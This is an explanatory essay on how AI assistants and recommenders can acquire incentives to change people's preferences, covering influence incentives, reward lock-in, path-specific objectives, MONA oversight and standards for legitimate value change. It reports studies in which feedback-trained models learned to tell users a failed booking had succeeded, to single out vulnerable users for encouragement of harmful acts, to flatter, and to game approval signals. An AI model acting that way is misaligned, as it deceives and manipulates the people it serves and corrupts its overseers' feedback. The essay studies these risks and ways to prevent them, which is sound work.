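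Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive using cases like this. Their inaction baseline is how the person's reward function would have developed if the assistant had always done nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes which developments can occur, or how likely they are, compared with this baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for it influences the person. With three steps, there is an influence incentive because the only best policy makes Bob a believer after the first step, whereas he would have stayed ordinary if the assistant had done nothing. With two steps, there is none because the best policy leaves him alone.

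The definition applies whether the influence is good or bad. An assistant that gets tired Diana off the couch has the same incentive as Bob's, and many people would welcome its influence. The definition also includes side effects, which earlier definitions left out. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change the person, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the agent gains nothing from the change itself.

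Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which real-time reward must create an influence incentive. It covers models with finitely many states and actions, no chance events and just two reward functions, the person's original one and a new one. The person acquires the new one only if the assistant takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and can never go back. The theorem then compares two long-run averages of real-time reward per step. If, for some positive ε,

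(average under some policy after the change) − (best average without the change) > ε

then every best policy changes the person, provided that the horizon, the number of steps the assistant plans for, is long enough. The reason is the one that applied to Bob. Whatever the change costs, the assistant pays it once, while the advantage grows by about ε or more with every further step.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he becomes ordinary again as soon as the assistant stops. His case shows that the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Those conditions are also easy to imagine outside a toy example. People become easier to please when their standards drop. If Alice stops worrying about her health, for example, a wider range of dinners will satisfy her.

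But to compare the averages, we need to know the same constant as in the example of the tired evenings. Adding 50 to every number in the new reward function doesn't change the person's choices, but it may give the assistant an incentive to change the person where it had none. So a designer who has learned everything about each reward function except that constant may still not know whether the assistant has this incentive.

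### Scoring everything by one set of preferences

A natural remedy is to give the assistant no credit for new preferences. Initial reward does this, so the assistant can't raise its score by making Alice easier to please.

The assistant may still gain by keeping the person as she is, or by keeping her from acting on a change of mind. If Bob is already a believer on the first day, the best policy under initial reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts back to his ordinary self by chance, the assistant pulls him back into believing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because if the assistant has kept him a believer, he will again say he wants the theories.

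They also work through an example in Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person gets points for finished soups, plus a bonus for doing the job they enjoy, and doing a job makes them enjoy it more. At first, the person cares only about serving plates. When they pass the onions, they could easily drop one into a pot, which would help the team. But a single onion would shift their taste halfway toward the onion job, and they would then serve fewer plates. A robot that maximizes initial reward therefore blocks their way.

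Real-time reward gives the robot the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so a person who loves onions can collect 2 more bonus points per soup than one who loves plates. The robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to enjoy onions.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward can even push a person away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Initial reward scores every step by Derek's original ambition, so the best policy is to get him writing and keep him writing, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet. The assistant gains nothing from his new aversion to poetry, which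 is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

Using final reward is also reasonable, since people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. But the assistant can change the values the person will judge by. With Bob, a single step is enough. If the assistant shows him a theory, he becomes a believer and scores being shown it at 100. If it does nothing, he remains ordinary Bob and scores that at 10. Real-time reward at least counted his initial dislike against the assistant, but final reward ignores it.

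Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models resembles final reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare finished replies, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. People may prefer a reply because it is better, or because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides what would count against it. The assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health until she is content with burgers would get a very good rating from her at the end of the year.

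### How far ahead the assistant plans

An assistant that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, which suggests that short horizons are safer. They do rule out any influence that takes longer than the horizon, and they leave less time for a costly change to pay off. (They also rule out teaching anyone something difficult.)

Clickbait shows the opposite effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader rates a day of solid news at 2 and a day of clickbait at 3, but feels cheated after the clickbait and rates everything at 1 from then on. A recommender that plans one day ahead chooses clickbait. Over three days, starting with clickbait gives a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while solid news every day gives 6, so a recommender that plans three days ahead chooses solid news and keeps the reader's trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer planning horizons partly to avoid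 clickbait.

A longer horizon would remove the incentive to publish clickbait early on but create an incentive to convert Bob. A system that serves millions of people will encounter both kinds of case, so no single horizon is safe for all of them. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial example in which the same influence alternates between optimal and suboptimal any number of times as the horizon grows.

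### Language models trained on approval

An influence incentive is a property of an objective and a model of how the person changes. A system trained on that objective may not find the policy that exploits the person. Bad behavior also doesn't prove that there was an incentive, because a model can learn flattery from the text it was first trained on. And a model may try to influence someone and fail. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and actions change. It reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

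*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) made this worry concrete by training a small, safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement, which the model learned to give within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) often showed little or no change.

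In another setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying but began to talk people out of their trips.

These results show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit raters who reward the wrong thing. They are weaker evidence for the slow steering in Theorem 1. The model replied only once in the conversations about harmful urges, so it couldn't gain by changing what a user would want later. The closest match is a setting where undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the next reply more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and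 colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than one or two steps did.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Twenty simulated people compared two messages, and the model learned from the one most of them preferred. Harmful content rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest relative rise was in disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts. The only decrease was in the other model's social media disinformation, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

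The audience's approval may not have caused all of these increases. In one sales experiment, training raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, or from about 9 to 15 in a test set of 1,024 products. Yet the trained model won only 50.08% of its contests against the untrained one, so customers can't have been rewarding the extra deception very much. However, El and Zou also tested one trained model's product descriptions on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

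Real users have also supplied the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people attach to about one in a thousand replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained a model to predict hearts, added its predictions to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version of the chatbot on at least a million prompts from live users. Giving hearts a small weight raised their rate by 9.7%, and three times that weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the replies became more bubbly.

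When hearts carried too much weight in its training, the chatbot began repeating endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues had noticed that people often give a heart when they close a conversation warmly. The chatbot had presumably learned to create the situation in which people give hearts, much as an assistant might keep Alice tired because she rates takeaway so highly when she is tired. The result doesn't suggest that users came to want different things from a chatbot.

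In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on ratings collected two years earlier and had 530 of the raters, from 52 countries, compare the fine-tuned versions blind with the original. The raters preferred the fine-tuned versions, which another model judged to be more sycophantic by 0.50 and more inclined to act like a friend by 0.63, on scales from 1 to 10. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with ratings about 2.25 points higher out of 100. Multiplying that by the 0.50 increase suggests that the added flattery accounted for about 1 point, while the same calculation gives about 2 points for more specific answers.

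Kirk and colleagues also tested simulated users like those in the earlier experiments. A simulated user that held its own conversations picked the real person's favorite of four models 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But simulated and real users rewarded sycophancy about equally, so the earlier simulations are more believable about sycophancy than about what a particular person prefers.

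Other evidence suggests that people's taste for agreement is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three collections of human judgments. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, still favored agreement by 23 points. Raters in the most international collection slightly disfavored it.

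Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The models weren't trained during this test, so they weren't responding to a new reward. Alice's assistant could become more flattering just because it has a longer file on her. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the evidence about training is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of the optimization algorithm.

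Even so, real users can give higher ratings to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. These ratings are observational, and users may simply have liked handing over a decision. But some people who sent messages Claude had written for them regretted it later, with some complaining that "it wasn't me". If the assistant's final reward came when the chat ended, its objective would not have counted this regret.

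People's preferences can change even when the assistant has no incentive to change them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI every day for four weeks. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would rather discuss personal matters with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned other topics, it fell from 83.1% to 81.6%. With the second group as a rough baseline, the difference is about 9 points. Daily practice at confiding in an AI could explain that difference, whatever objective the AI was trained on.

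*Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalized and ordinary models over five days of advice-seeking with 992 people. It attributed several changes in how people interacted with the models mainly to repeated use rather than personalization. A company that measured only its personalized assistant, before and after, could easily have credited or blamed personalization for changes that the ordinary model also produced.

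## Objectives that remove or limit the incentive

An assistant has a reason to change Alice only if it gains something by doing so. A designer can try to remove that gain without first deciding which Alice is right, and there are several proposals for doing so. But removing the incentive to change people for the worse usually also removes the incentive to change them for the better.

### Planning as if the person were out of reach

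Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin with what they call delicate state. A part of the state is delicate if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be. Users' political opinions are an example. Few people want a programmer to specify which opinions users should have, and a recommender with an incentive to change them could do a lot of damage.

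Farquhar and colleagues don't look for the right reward for such a state. They make sure the assistant can't earn anything through it. An assistant can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For example, it suggests a late film, the film makes Alice tired, and her tiredness raises the score of tomorrow's takeaway. A path-specific objective rewards only effects that take other paths:

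1. The designer divides the state into a delicate part z and an ordinary part s.
2. The designer picks a default action, such as doing nothing, and estimates how z would develop after it.
3. For each action it could take, the assistant predicts how s would develop, while keeping z on its default course.
4. The assistant takes the action with the highest total reward in that prediction.

So where the usual objective scores an action a by

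reward(s after a, z after a)

the path-specific objective scores it by

reward(s after a, z after the default action)

The designer can estimate the default course of z by simulating a trusted policy, using a general rule for how such states tend to change, or assuming that z stays as it is now. Beyond a single step, no experiment can check the result without further assumptions. Nobody can observe a month in which Alice eats the burgers but keeps the mood and habits she would have had without them.

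Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and assumes it won't change. It plans as if the person would still block the short way after a push, so it expects to earn nothing from pushing and takes the long way for 1.

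If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short way, because it replans from the actual state at every step. It has no reason to pull them out. When the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident, and its average reward rose to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a simple penalty for pushing would also solve this example. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can list in advance the actions to penalize.

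### Choosing what the assistant may use

The designer has to decide which parts of the state are delicate, and the two readings of Alice lead to different answers. Suppose the designer protects only her preferences. On the stable-preference reading, her stress is ordinary state, so the assistant may use it as a means. A designer who counts stress as part of what she currently prefers will protect it too.

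In the tired-evenings example, a constant added to the ratings determined whether the assistant gained by getting Alice to bed or by keeping her up. If the designer makes tiredness delicate, neither raises the assistant's score, because it scores tomorrow's dinner as if she will be as tired as she would have been by default. This protects her from an error in the ratings that her dinner orders can't reveal. But if she stays up too late every night by default, the assistant also has nothing to gain by helping her sleep.

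Treating hunger as ordinary state can give an assistant a reason to delay lunch, even though nearly everyone agrees that it is better to be fed. A meal can be worth more the hungrier Alice is, as in Keramati and Gutkin's general formula, so an assistant that scored only the meals it served would gain by waiting. Treating hunger as delicate state prevents this if the designer assumes that hunger stays at its present level. If the default is instead that the assistant does nothing, Alice gets hungrier by herself, so a late lunch still scores more.

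Whether something is a preference doesn't settle whether a designer should treat it as delicate. Bob's belief in a conspiracy isn't a preference, but a designer should probably treat it as delicate. Alice's taste for fennel is a preference, but few people would mind if an assistant developed it by serving her good fennel. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision, and someone has to make it before their method can be applied.

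Farquhar and colleagues made such a choice in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in the topics they saw, and those who liked their recommendations visited more often. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as ordinary, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Over 100 runs, path-specific training slowed the drift in interests and left accuracy about the same, whichever way they estimated the default. It added less than 15% to the training time.

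However, the drift didn't stop. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users always became more interested in what they saw. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favorite topics, which shifts their interests faster even if its objective doesn't reward the change.

Bob's case shows that such a side effect can last indefinitely. Suppose he already believes in the conspiracy but would return to his ordinary self under the default, which is to show him nothing. The path-specific assistant shows him a theory today because he rates it at 100 today. It predicts that he will be ordinary tomorrow, whatever it does, and plans to stop then. But the theory keeps him a believer, so the next day the assistant makes the same calculation and shows him another. This repeats each day, and Bob stays a believer even though the assistant never has any incentive to keep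 him one.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but they know of no way to prove stability. Carroll and colleagues count side effects in their definition of an influence incentive, so by that definition the assistant that keeps Bob a believer may well have one.

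### Penalizing the shift

A system can estimate its influence on a person and be penalized for it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted changes with changes they consider safe.

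They use two standards of safety: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. For each item the user picks, the new recommender's reward is the sum of the item's value under the user's current preferences, under the initial ones, and under the ones that random recommendations would have produced.

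Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle and made users more predictable in some directions than in others. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so a far-sighted one had a reason to move people there. With access to the true model of the users, the recommenders scored as follows:

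| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but the users' earlier selves would have found its recommendations worthless. The penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The sum was expected to rise because the recommender was trained on it. The more interesting result is that a policy could do so much better by the other two standards and still keep most of the engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a company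 would notice a drop of about 30%.

A real company would have to learn the user model from data. When they trained and graded the recommenders with a learned model, the recommender without the penalty appeared to score 7.17 in total, but its true score was 3.36. The penalized recommender appeared to score 15.15, and its true score was 15.52. The learned model ranked the two correctly but was least accurate about the recommender that changed people most. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so it can't show how often manipulating real users would raise a recommender's score.

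Suppose Alice has changed her mind, and would have done so without the assistant too. With the invented ratings of 5 for salad and 2 for fast food before the change, and 3 and 4 after it, the sum is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 for salad and 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 for fast food. She still gets salad, because her old preference for salad outweighs her newer, weaker preference for fast food. As before, that result depends on putting the old and new ratings on one scale.

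### Four rules for a person who may change

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare several objectives meant to limit an AI's influence on people. The table applies four of them to two cases. In the first, Diana is tired, and an AI trainer could get her to exercise. In the second, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Objective | What it maximizes | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
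| Natural-shift reward | Total reward, scored by the preferences the person would probably have had under inaction | Does nothing | Gets him writing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Reward by current preferences, using only policies under which the person develops as under inaction | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | Reward for the present step only | Does nothing while she is tired | Gets him writing |
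| ParetoUD | No single score; every self the person could become must do at least as well as under inaction | Does nothing | Does nothing |

All four rules leave ordinary Bob alone, and they also leave Diana on the couch. Any such rule that protects Bob must leave Diana there, because the two cases are mathematically the same.

Natural-shift reward avoids some lock-in by letting the standard move as the person would have moved. It fails Derek because his ambition would have survived inaction, so the assistant scores his whole unhappy career by it. It can fail Alice in a different way. If p is the probability that she would have acquired her new preferences by now without the assistant, the scores are

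salad: 5(1 − p) + 3p = 5 − 2p

fast food: 2(1 − p) + 4p = 2 + 2p

Salad scores higher until p exceeds three quarters. If p is 0.6 and Alice has changed her mind, the assistant keeps serving her salad she no longer wants, because it scores each dinner by averaging over the preferences she might have had. Recalculating p every evening from her present condition would fix this, but any change the assistant had already caused would then become part of the new starting point.

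Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant serves Alice's current preferences but must not change the probability of any way those preferences might develop without its influence. It may choose among restaurants that won't affect her tastes, but it may not recommend a cookbook that makes her one percent more likely to enjoy vegetables next year. Taken literally, the rule forbids nearly everything a long-term assistant does, and in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, it permits only inaction.

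### When every self has a veto

ParetoUD is the only one of the four that looks for good influence. Its name is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

total R_θ under the policy ≥ total R_θ under inaction

Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose one where no self could do better without another doing worse. Inaction always passes, and it is the only policy that passes when every alternative makes things worse by the standards of at least one self, as with Bob and Diana.

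Carroll and colleagues also give a case where the rule does lead to action. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits persuading Taylor either way but gives no basis for choosing between the two careers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that voting methods might divide the gains among the selves more fairly.

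Agreement among a person's selves also doesn't guarantee that the person will be happy. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Each possible Charlie rates this at least as highly as drinking one, so an assistant following ParetoUD frightens him. His own rating of his day falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and disappointed. They mark this result as hard to assess.

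The veto belongs to every self that the assistant could produce, including Bob the believer, even if nobody ever shows Bob a theory. If ordinary Bob would enjoy an article that debunks the conspiracy, the rule still forbids it, because the believer he might have become would hate it. Oddly, a more persuasive assistant would be more restricted, since it could turn people into a wider range of selves and would have to satisfy all of them.

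### What would have happened otherwise

Except for myopic reward, these rules compare the assistant with inaction, and for Alice it isn't obvious what inaction is. Her assistant might carry on with her original instruction, so that a salad arrives. She might have no assistant and order a burger herself. Or the assistant might ignore her message, leaving her to eat cold leftovers. Add a noodle soup that both the original and the new Alice rate at 4, and suppose that both rate the leftovers at 1. ParetoUD then gives different advice for each baseline:

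| If the assistant does nothing, Alice eats | Original Alice's rating | New Alice's rating | What ParetoUD recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 3 | Salad |
| Fast food | 2 | 4 | Noodle soup |
| Cold leftovers | 1 | 1 | Salad or noodle soup |

If Alice would otherwise get a burger, the rule allows a compromise that neither version of her minds. But it blocks the same compromise if she would otherwise get a salad, because the original Alice would lose a point. The designer therefore settles most of the disagreement between the two Alices by choosing the baseline, perhaps without noticing.

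Some systems, such as news feeds, always have to show something, so they cannot do nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing solid news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. Random recommendations are not neutral either. They caused drift in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, and in the one by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues they moved users toward the opposite end of the range from the unpenalized recommenders. A penalty for departing from the effects of random recommendations therefore rewards a recommender for reproducing those effects.

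The baseline also becomes harder to estimate over time. A designer might reasonably guess how Alice would have lived without her assistant if she has used it for only a week, but once she has shopped and planned with it for five years, any such guess would be largely made up.

Even a baseline that everyone could measure might be a bad standard. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for a person whose current path involves addiction or violence. It suggests comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, whose pupils are supposed to change. That seems sensible, and a good human trainer could serve as the baseline for Diana. But a designer who chooses that baseline has already decided that she should exercise.

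### One step at a time

Myopic reward needs no baseline, but it has the limits of any short planning horizon.

A far-sighted system is also easy to build by accident. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, YouTube's recommender in 2016 picked each video to maximize the viewer's predicted watch time for the whole session. It considered only one choice at a time, but it learned its predictions from what viewers did after earlier recommendations. If a video tended to lead to three more hours of viewing, its predicted watch time rose. Deploying such a system, collecting new data and retraining it is in effect a standard method of long-term planning in reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the best long-term policy, including any influence on viewers that the policy involves.

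Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way to get useful foresight without this problem. Their system optimizes one step at a time, but its reward has two parts:

immediate reward + an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later

The overseer must judge the action without seeing its outcome. Diana's trainer would then nudge her if a human coach thought nudging would help, but it would have no incentive to find, by trial and error, a sequence of messages that makes her dependent on it. When approval depended on outcomes, multi-step exploits could return, as they could with session watch time.

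The method doesn't remove the incentive to win undeserved approval with a single action, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues name sycophancy as an example. If Alice is the overseer, her assistant still gains by making tonight's suggestion sound wise. If someone else is the overseer, that person decides which changes in Alice count as useful. The experiments involved coding, loan decisions and a simple grid game, so they test whether the method prevents multi-step cheating, not how it works for a person whose values change. The method may also reduce performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize, and its inventors did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

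### Leaving the defense to the user

If a company keeps an objective that rewards influence, its users can try to limit the effects by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models this response to a recommender. When everyone else stays passive, a person who lowers their click rate step by step limits the drift in their opinions better than one who keeps it fixed.

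*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) is less encouraging. It models a user whose clicks don't always reflect her real interests and an algorithm that maximizes engagement. She can teach the algorithm what she really wants, but only if she plans far enough ahead. If she plans less far ahead than the minimum for her type of user, the algorithm aligns her with its objective instead. The paper finds that it helps if she can signal her wishes through a small effort that brings no direct reward, because she then doesn't have to stop using the service to show what she wants.

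If Alice's delivery app worked like this, she would have to turn down tonight's burger partly to influence what the app offers her next month. She would be planning ahead during the kind of week when, at her request, an assistant was supposed to refuse for her.

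## Standards for legitimate change

People pay teachers and therapists to change them. Someone who signs up for a literature course hopes to start caring about books that bore her now, and a man who sees a therapist about his temper hopes to stop wanting revenge. An assistant that never affected what people care about couldn't help either of them.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well assistants support people's control over their own lives, comes close to such a rule. Its grading scheme for value manipulation deducts five points if a reply directly pressures the user to abandon a stated value, and three if it steers the user away by subtle tactics, which include unsolicited counterarguments. If Alice announces that pleasure now matters more to her than health, a friend might ask how she will feel about that at seventy, but an assistant that argued this way would lose points.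 The scheme is too broad as a definition of manipulation, because it would count most good friends as manipulative, though it may be a sensible default for software that talks to huge numbers of people.

The same benchmark deducts seven points if a reply doesn't point out a factual error, and the two rules can conflict. If Alice says she has stopped caring about her diet because diet barely affects health, the assistant has to correct her, and the correction may change what she cares about.

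In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran call it implausible to prevent AI systems from having any influence on people's preferences. People form some preferences only when asked about them, so even a neutral question can influence what they prefer. Many institutions also shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to make children value fairness and self-control, and anti-smoking campaigns try to make smokers want to quit.

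A useful standard therefore has to separate good influence from bad. Two cases with the same outcome are a hard test. In both, Alice's ratings start at 5 for salad and 2 for fast food and end at 3 for salad and 4 for fast food, and she asks her assistant to drop the old rule.

In one case, she reads about nutrition for a month, including articles that disagree with each other, and talks to her doctor. She learns that her diet will probably extend her life by less than she had assumed. While thinking it over, she also notices that she wouldn't give up this many good dinners even for the longer extension she had assumed. So both her beliefs and her values have changed.

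In the other case, she reads nothing. Instead, as in the story by Carroll and colleagues, an assistant rewarded for her satisfaction soothes her worries about her health for months, until she stops worrying.

### Asking Alice afterwards

The simplest standard is to ask Alice whether she is glad about the change. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test like this for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. According to Pettigrew (2022) in *Nudging for changing selves*, a nudge passes if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no errors of reasoning.

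These conditions make the test stronger than a thumbs-up. If the assistant told Alice something false, she would find that out from the full evidence and might take back her approval. But the evidence won't restore her old concern for her health, so she may learn exactly what the assistant did and why, and still be grateful that it stopped her worrying.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a more extreme example. He imagines that he is firmly opposed to adopting a child and that his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child. When he learns of the government's methods, he is happy that it used them, because raising this child is now the most important thing in his life. The nudge passes the test, though hardly anyone would call it compatible with his autonomy.

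Like final reward, the test is circular, because Alice judges the process by the values it produced. Asking about her second-order preferences doesn't solve this because, as Pettigrew points out, they often change along with the first-order ones. The reassured Alice may well be glad to be someone who doesn't fuss about food.

We could ask whether a person endorses their preferences at a different time, but we have to specify when. If they must endorse their preferences while they have them, an addict who endorses the addiction counts as autonomous. If they must endorse them in advance, many happy parents don't count as autonomous, because before becoming parents they didn't want the preferences they have now. Alice, before she changes, might also reject both of her possible futures.

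A person could tell her assistant in advance that she would accept a change of mind that came from reading, but not one that came from being soothed. This would distinguish the two cases regardless of the values either process produced. It only works for processes she can foresee, and few people think to leave such instructions.

Alice's later view of the change is still useful evidence. Her regret would be strong evidence against the change, because she would be judging it by values that the change itself had altered. Her approval would be only weak evidence in its favor, because either the reading or the reassurance would lead her to approve.

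### Self-determination

We can also judge a change in Alice's values by how it happened, ignoring what she ends up wanting. The case for doing this with AI systems rests on three premises: people's values can change, some of these changes are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems can affect their course. Designers therefore need to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and obstructing legitimate ones, which is called the value change problem.

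Whether a change of mind is legitimate depends on how it happens, as with governments in politics. A government that wins a fair election is legitimate even if its policies are bad, and Alice's change of mind can be legitimate even if it is bad for her. People who disagree about whether she should eat burgers can therefore still agree that brainwashing is an illegitimate way to change her mind.

Self-determination is one candidate for the right procedure. Under this standard, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it. Alice's month of reading does well, and so does what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, in which a person works toward a value they can't yet fully appreciate. For example, someone may keep cooking vegetables for weeks because she suspects there is something in them to love, and she can give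 up at any point.

The reassurance is harder to judge. Alice chose to use the assistant and could have closed it on any evening, so this isn't like indoctrination by a cult. But she couldn't redirect a process she hadn't noticed, and the reassurance eased the worries that might have made her notice it. Self-determination comes in degrees, and the reassurance left Alice with less of it than the reading did, but still some.

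Sharma and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their study of conversations with Claude. They looked for cases where the AI changed a user's moral judgments in ways that don't reflect the user's authentic values, such as when the user uncritically adopts a confident moral verdict. Someone who reads a transcript can check whether Alice questioned a verdict, but is much less likely to learn which version of Alice is the authentic one.

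The two processes also differ in how they would have responded to different evidence. If the evidence had shown that burgers were worse for Alice than she thought, her reading would probably have made her more careful. The assistant would have soothed her anyway, since its reward depended on her satisfaction. Researchers could test this by giving copies of an assistant different medical results and comparing what they tell her. But many good changes, such as a parent coming to love an adopted child, don't depend on evidence that could have come out the other way.

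Self-determination has trouble with other cases too. People who join a new group of friends or colleagues usually take on some of its values without deciding to, and most of us accept this. Brain damage and heroin both seem clearly illegitimate as sources of new values. Yet antidepressants also act on the brain, and many patients welcome the change in their outlook. Consent seems to explain only part of the difference, because a patient can agree to a drug without knowing about a rare side effect that then transforms them.

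Even informed consent at every step may not be enough to make a change in values legitimate. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, so he accepts. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, and he may end up with values that would have horrified him at the start. He could commit in advance to stopping after one pill, but his later self may object to that commitment.

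Another weakness is that people sometimes have good reason to give up the power to change course. Stopping halfway across a swaying bridge, for example, can be more dangerous than either staying off it or crossing it. Alice's original instruction also limited her power to change course, so it would be suspect if legitimacy required that she could always redirect the process.

Some of what we call value change is only a change in the means to a person's ultimate values. A stricter objection is that all of it is, and that people don't want their ultimate values to change at all. But few people could list ultimate values they would want to keep forever, and Parfit's donor didn't want Venice saved as a means to anything.

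Defenders of self-determination accept that this standard rules out some beneficial changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful overnight, unless everyone affected had some way to refuse. Defenders would rather lose such benefits than let whoever holds the button decide which values are improvements.

### Causing change and obstructing it

A recommender that can influence people can predict them better either by learning more about what they want or by making them want things that are easier to predict. For example, an assistant might narrow Alice's tastes until she orders the same burger every Friday. Recommenders tend to favor popular items and make what people watch less varied.

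Recommenders don't necessarily make people more predictable in general. Many pick the item a user is most likely to click on now, and clickbait can make later behavior harder to predict. A recommender may also be rewarded more for an erratic customer who spends freely than for a steady one who doesn't. Some of the lost variety may be a side effect that no objective rewards, much as television changed people's evenings without anyone planning it.

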